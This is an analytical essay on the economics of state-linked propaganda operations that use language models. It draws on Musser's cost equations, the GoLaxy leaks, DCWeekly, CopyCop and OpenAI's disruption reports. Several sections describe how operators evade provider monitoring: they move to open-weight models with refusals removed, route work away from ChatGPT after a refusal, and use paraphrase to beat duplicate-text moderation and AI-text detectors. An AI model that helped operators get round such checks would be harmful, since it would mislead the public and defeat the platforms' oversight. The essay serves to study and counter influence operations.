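*P* includes only lost working time, but being caught can also lead to publicity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. A public report like this can help social media platforms find an operation's other accounts, and it may embarrass whoever paid for the work.

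The thresholds are very sensitive to how much the operator loses each time it is caught. Suppose each catch cost it $1,000 in lost personas. With human writers as the only alternative, the deterrent rate at the midpoints would fall from one draft in 34 to one in 5,000. With the 70 percent open-weight model available, the operator would switch to that model if just one draft in 190,000 were caught.

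If a well-informed operator has an open-weight alternative, a larger penalty does not raise the maximum cost that monitoring can impose. Neither *P* nor λ appears in the formula for that maximum, so a larger penalty only makes the operator switch sooner. An operator who underestimates the risk can lose much more, though, and nobody outside the company knows λ. The equations also leave out the value of what a company learns by watching an operation, which it can no longer do once the operator leaves.

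Musser doubted that propagandists would always take the cheapest option. Faked images and video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, although analysts in the 2010s had predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes. AI-generated images became common in disinformation only after easy-to-use tools appeared. This suggested to him that ease of use may matter more to propagandists than capability. Some may stay with a familiar chatbot even when it costs them more, and others may give up on language models after one ban. Monitoring would be more effective against both groups than the formula implies.

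### Fine-tuning is cheap, training from scratch is not

An operator can also pay to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a small set of examples suited to the task. Musser used a price of $600 because Stanford researchers had spent less than that to bring an open model to about the level of GPT-3.5. He assumed the fine-tuned model would be 85 percent reliable, the same as a monitored model with a detection rate of 0.1 percent.

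At the midpoints, monitoring at that rate adds 0.7 cents to each draft, so the $600 pays for itself after about 88,000 drafts. Over the full range of inputs, Musser's average break-even point is 130,000 drafts, with a 95 percent interval of 38,000 to 420,000. Elsewhere the paper gives 250,000 for a nearly identical case without explaining the difference. Both numbers are small compared with a campaign of several million posts. For a campaign of 10,000 posts, though, the $600 adds 6 cents to each one, so the monitored model is cheaper.

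Training a model from scratch costs far more. Musser used a published estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and assumed that all of the resulting model's drafts would be usable. Compared with the fine-tuned model, whose drafts were usable 85 percent of the time, that would save about 1.3 cents per post with inputs at their midpoints, so an operator would need to produce about 360 million posts to recover the investment. Averaged over all inputs, the break-even point is 410 million posts, with an interval of 82 million to 1.1 billion. Serbia and Saudi Arabia, the largest sources in Twitter's data, each had about 17 million posts.

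Musser therefore expected that states, including China, would have little reason to train their own propaganda models. Political scientists have estimated that China's government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, and at that volume it could recover the $4.6 million cost of training a model in less than a year. But Musser argued that someone might release a better free model before then, and that the comments come from many separate officials, none of whom would gain by paying for the training.

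The first answer has held up well, because open-weight models have stayed close to closed ones. The second is weaker, because a contractor could spread the cost of training over many clients. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) describes a large Chinese industry of for-profit firms that sell opinion monitoring, and often tools for managing online commenters, to thousands of government bodies. But the industry is fragmented and competitive, so no single firm is likely to handle most of those 448 million comments.

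Musser notes that a custom model good enough to need no human reviewer would pay for itself after 10.7 million posts, compared with using human writers. Compared with using the $600 model and a reviewer, it would take about 43 million posts, using the same averages, which a large state might reach in a few years. Even then, training a custom model makes sense only if no downloadable model can also work without a reviewer.

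### GoLaxy: what a Chinese contractor used

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, allow a partial check. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the firm in 2010, though Defense One (2025) noted no public confirmation of direct government control. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained the documents and later put them online. (This Goldstein is not the co-author of the January 2023 report.) In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was already using AI-generated narratives in influence operations.

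According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, GoLaxy created fake personas with tools including DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. It allegedly used the personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to defend Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. But DeepSeek released that model, R1, only in January 2025, so if GoLaxy ran personas in those campaigns, it used something else. Axios could not verify the documents behind the claims, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Benson gave a similar account of DeepSeek-driven personas in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

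No language model's name appears in the archive's searchable text, but many other pages are images. The dated papers run from 2020 to 2024. Brett Goldstein told Thomson of *The Register* that some of the documents refer to DeepSeek. The clearest evidence of a specific model is an advertisement, Huanqiu's *中科天玑携Deepseek发布全要素AI舆情系统* (2025), for a GoLaxy product that runs on DeepSeek and on Shenji, a model from the Chinese computer maker Sugon. The product monitors public opinion, and the examples include consumer complaints and neighbourhood disputes.

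The documents are also vague about what GoLaxy had put into use. In scripts for presentations to senior officials, GoLaxy claims that state bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, had deployed parts of its "smart propaganda" system, GoPro. The scripts mention analysis of events and "guidance" of opinion, but do not specify that the deployed parts included the writing tools, which were meant to help human authors continue a text, reword a draft several ways or produce a long article. GoLaxy also claims several hundred bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, but admits that this work had only begun. A weekly report on Taiwan from December 2023, six weeks before the election, analyses about 634,000 posts and reactions and recommends using an "internet army" against the ruling party's messages. The report is good evidence of monitoring and political advice, but not of machine-written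 posts.

Ohlberg's assessment is more cautious than the early press coverage. The fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing, and most products in the industry depended on human operators. GoLaxy had also struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

The evidence mostly supports Musser on the choice of model. GoLaxy did some of its own research, and a plan for 2021 assigned six people to text generation and the strategy for distributing it. But in a planning presentation, GoLaxy tells staff to move from in-house development to integrating or adapting existing technology wherever possible. Ohlberg finds the same approach across the industry, where firms build models such as R1 directly into their products or use them as a base for their own models. Adapting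 R1 is much closer to Musser's $600 option than to his $4.6 million one. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret state programme, which might not appear in a contractor's files.

Ohlberg points out that these firms have trouble finding skilled staff who can write in foreign languages, which may be a bigger reason for them to use language models than saving on wages. In Musser's terms, such writers would probably have a higher *w* or a lower *L* than the Russian commenters on whom he based his estimates, so a downloaded model would save a Chinese operator more per post.

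## September 2023 to 2026: what operators did with language models

Musser thought propagandists had a strong incentive to use language models but might be slow to act on it. A private firm that sells propaganda keeps whatever it saves. A government office may gain nothing from a lower wage bill, and a department whose standing depends on its headcount would lose standing by cutting staff. The effect of propaganda on opinion is also very hard to measure, so in-house teams may face no pressure to become more efficient. Musser noted that governments were moving this work to private firms, and expected those firms to adopt the technology most readily. Habit and a preference for easy tools, which he saw in the slow uptake of deepfakes, could add to the delay.

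### DCWeekly: from copied news to rewritten news

On 20 September 2023, about six weeks after Musser's paper came out, a Russian operation began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles for its website DCWeekly. The site posed as an American news outlet, with an off-the-shelf design and made-up journalists. Its everyday news served mainly to make the fabricated stories it also published look credible. One of these, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

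Morgan Wack and three colleagues studied the change in a 2025 paper, *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same main title as the study of deepfakes and political consultants mentioned earlier. Until September 2023, DCWeekly copied its everyday news word for word from a few sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. Then the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

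Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's whole archive before the operation became public and analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its earlier level. They chose a cautious baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The topics changed too. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and scored how evenly each article was spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics, because the score measures variety within articles. According to a separate classifier, the site published much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and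 Israel. The site had begun taking stories from Fox News and translated stories from Russian state media, which probably explains part of the shift.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

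This is the best evidence of what a real operation gained from a language model, but it does not test Musser's cost equations. The researchers could not observe what DCWeekly spent, and they could not rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff. More importantly, Musser compared a language model with paid writers, and DCWeekly had no paid writers for its everyday news. Copying and pasting an article takes very little labour, so the model may have saved hardly any wages.

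The model probably cost DCWeekly so little that it didn't need to save much to be worthwhile. Musser mentions that GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4. If DCWeekly paid that price, a 1,000-token article cost about a fifth of a cent to write, and 20,000 of them about $40, excluding the source text the model had to read. The operator got original wording and a political slant. The model accidentally left instructions in some articles, which show that the operator wanted a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, and stories that favoured Republicans. The operator also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

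Those leaked instructions also suggest that some articles were published without anyone reading them first. DCWeekly was closer to full automation than to Musser's human-machine team, and unreviewed articles were probably good enough to serve as camouflage.

### CopyCop moves to its own servers

After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, similar sites soon appeared. The security firm Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop and attributes it to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. In May 2024, CopyCop registered 120 new websites within three days, starting the day after the firm published its first report on the network. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), these sites rewrote news articles within a day of publication and credited them to more than 1,000 invented journalists.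 By early June, almost nobody on social media had shared the machine-written articles.

By 2025 the CopyCop network had added over 300 sites in a single year and had probably stopped relying on OpenAI. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely runs a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, modified to remove its refusals. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury report that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the servers.

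Musser's formula predicts this switch to open-weight models, but Dougan gave a different reason for it. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and that none was very good at amplifying Russian news. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model on. In Musser's terms, he was complaining about low reliability on his task. The threat of a ban may also have mattered, but he did not mention it.

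The new model made obvious mistakes. An article on one fake American site included a line saying that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Another included a message that the source text was unclear, with a request for more context. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these failures. A reviewer would have caught them in seconds, but CopyCop evidently decided that an occasional exposed article would cost less than a reviewer. That may have been correct, since it could register 40 websites a day.

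The network's fabricated scandals drew much larger audiences than its bulk text. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original CopyCop fabrication or received a mention on social media. The other 29 republished news rewritten by a language model. The fabrications, which include forged documents, deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, regularly attracted a large genuine audience after pro-Russian influencers with existing followings promoted them. In 2024 Recorded Future judged that people had probably written this targeted material.

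### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has reported on influence operations since May 2024, when it linked a website that published dissidents' personal details to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, some of them scams or hacking. Four reports from 2026 together describe nine influence operations or clusters of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four, and the June report describes two from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes one, which promoted a self-described expert institute in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one from Russia and one from Iran. These counts cannot show whether misuse is growing, because they depend on what OpenAI detects and chooses to publish.

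OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Category 3 means an operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means it has broken into mainstream media. The table lists five of the 2026 cases.

| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (for hire; Argentina) | Short articles and comments about the arrest of an alleged cult leader | Single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
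| No Bell (Russia; Africa) | Posts and long articles on geopolitics | One page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | Posts and batches of comments | Widely followed X and Telegram accounts | High 3 |
| Dark Clark (Russia; Latin America) | Internal reports and forged documents | News outlets repeated false stories, according to the operators | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Articles, comments and internal reports | Almost 100 articles placed under fake names | 4 |

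Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the October cases as the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. Strictly, only the category 5 rating was new, since two of the February cases had already reached the bottom of category 4.

The operations in categories 4 and 5 did best when they got material into existing news outlets. No Bell, for instance, published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. Cheap text helps little with this tactic, because a hundred articles by human writers would cost $1,500 at the rate one Chinese content service charges, $15 an article. A language model's fluent Spanish or English may be worth far more to such an operator than the money it saves.

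Dark Clark, the highest-rated case, relied least on machine-written propaganda. Its operators ran a fake research centre and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly did not see them using its models to produce campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that much of what the centre published was original research by staff in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

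Musser's model leaves out the use of language models for clerical work. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Russians' updates to their bosses exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also wrote work reports with ChatGPT and asked it for code to automate logins across social media platforms. Writing a report on a monitored service saves an official a few minutes but can expose the whole operation, so the risk outweighs the benefit. The operators either underestimated the chance of getting caught or did not think about it.

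Some operators divided their work between monitored and private models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally installed copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found posts matching the campaign, but its models did not appear to have written them. The refusal delayed the operator by at most two weeks. The user kept using ChatGPT for reports, the sort of habit Musser had suspected, and this is how OpenAI learned of the operation.

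### More text, but not better text

Musser had expected language models to improve the writing as well as cut its cost, which would free propagandists to build more believable personas. In *Cheap Tricks*, a review for the research firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI mainly helped the operations they examined produce more material faster. The material had poor grammar, broken text and stiff synthetic presenters, and few people outside the operations' own networks engaged with it. They also found no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign of the kind described in the GoLaxy documents.

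Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, is a less clear-cut example. It collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and the comments on others looked fake. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the audience, though many people watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also describe CopyCop's engagement as minimal, but they cite the French agency VIGINUM, which found that the operation had achieved very high visibility. The disagreement is probably due to the difference between CopyCop's bulk text and its targeted fabrications.

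Earlier experiments found that even older models could write convincing propaganda, so low-quality output does not prove that the models write badly. Many operators probably used the savings to produce more text and skipped the review. Others took more care. A manager gave No Bell's author edits and detailed feedback, and both No Bell and Trolling Stone tried to remove em-dashes, which readers associate with AI, though removing them left a garbled sentence in one No Bell article.

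Rewording a message for each account was one of the clearest improvements Musser expected. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reworded messages persuade people better than pasted copies. They took repeated posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them. The paraphrases had a 44 percent more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people the copies, the paraphrases, or unrelated control posts.

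Neither version significantly increased belief in the claims overall, although the paraphrases had a larger effect on Republicans' belief than on Democrats'. Paraphrased posts raised people's estimates of how much of the public accepted the campaign's broad story by 1.7 points over the control group. Copied posts raised those estimates by 1.2 points, but neither that increase nor the half-point difference between the two versions was statistically significant. Copied posts also made people less willing to share them, while paraphrased posts did not.

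So far, paraphrasing has shown at most a small advantage with readers. It may be more useful for evading moderators, who have long looked for identical wording. Dash and colleagues found that current AI-text detectors failed to recognise the paraphrases, so a platform can't simply replace checks for identical wording with these detectors.

### What an account is worth

The Fish Food case is close to a natural experiment on distribution. Its main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers had 57. The tweets cost the same to produce, though their wording differed and six is a small sample. Their reach depended on the accounts' existing audiences, as the sceptics had argued.

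The same user drafted plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. One proposal included recruiting local agents and staging large events. If an operation with that budget also published 100,000 social media posts a year, human writers would cost about $36,000 at the midpoints of Musser's ranges, or 6 percent of the budget. A human-machine team would cut that cost by about $27,000, a useful saving but not enough to determine whether the campaign went ahead.

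For an operation that relies on disposable accounts, the price of an account matters more as text gets cheaper. Trolling Stone's instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by its own count. If an account posts 20 times a day and lasts three days, its 60 posts cost about $22 with human writers and $6 with a human-machine team. A $10 replacement account would cost less than half as much as the human-written posts but more than the machine-assisted ones. An account that costs a few cents would barely affect the total in either case. Operators can also buy accounts that already have a history. No Bell's Kenya Watchtower page was previously called Farmtown5, which suggests that it came from an unrelated supplier.

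### Which operations get caught

All of these operations were caught, and careless operations are easier to catch. Researchers can date DCWeekly's switch to the day because the site published its own instructions. In 2024 Recorded Future saw fewer traces of AI on CopyCop's sites and took this as a sign that the operators were hiding it. An operation that reviewed every draft might leave no traces, so published cases probably understate both the quality of machine-written propaganda and the number of operators who use it. The effect on estimates of reach is harder to judge, because an operation can go unnoticed either because its audience is small or because its personas are convincing enough that the audience never suspects them.

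Companies also select what they publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. None of the influence operations in the report used Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This is consistent with the idea that weaker models are enough for propagandists, but it could equally be because access to the strongest models was restricted.

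Each company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. No Bell's user appears to have made images with Google's Gemini, and the Chinese police-linked user used DeepSeek and Qwen for work that never reached OpenAI. When an operator runs everything on its own servers, as CopyCop very likely does, investigators have to work from what it publishes. People did most of the research that Dark Clark published, and if its operators had written their reports with a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had very little to find.
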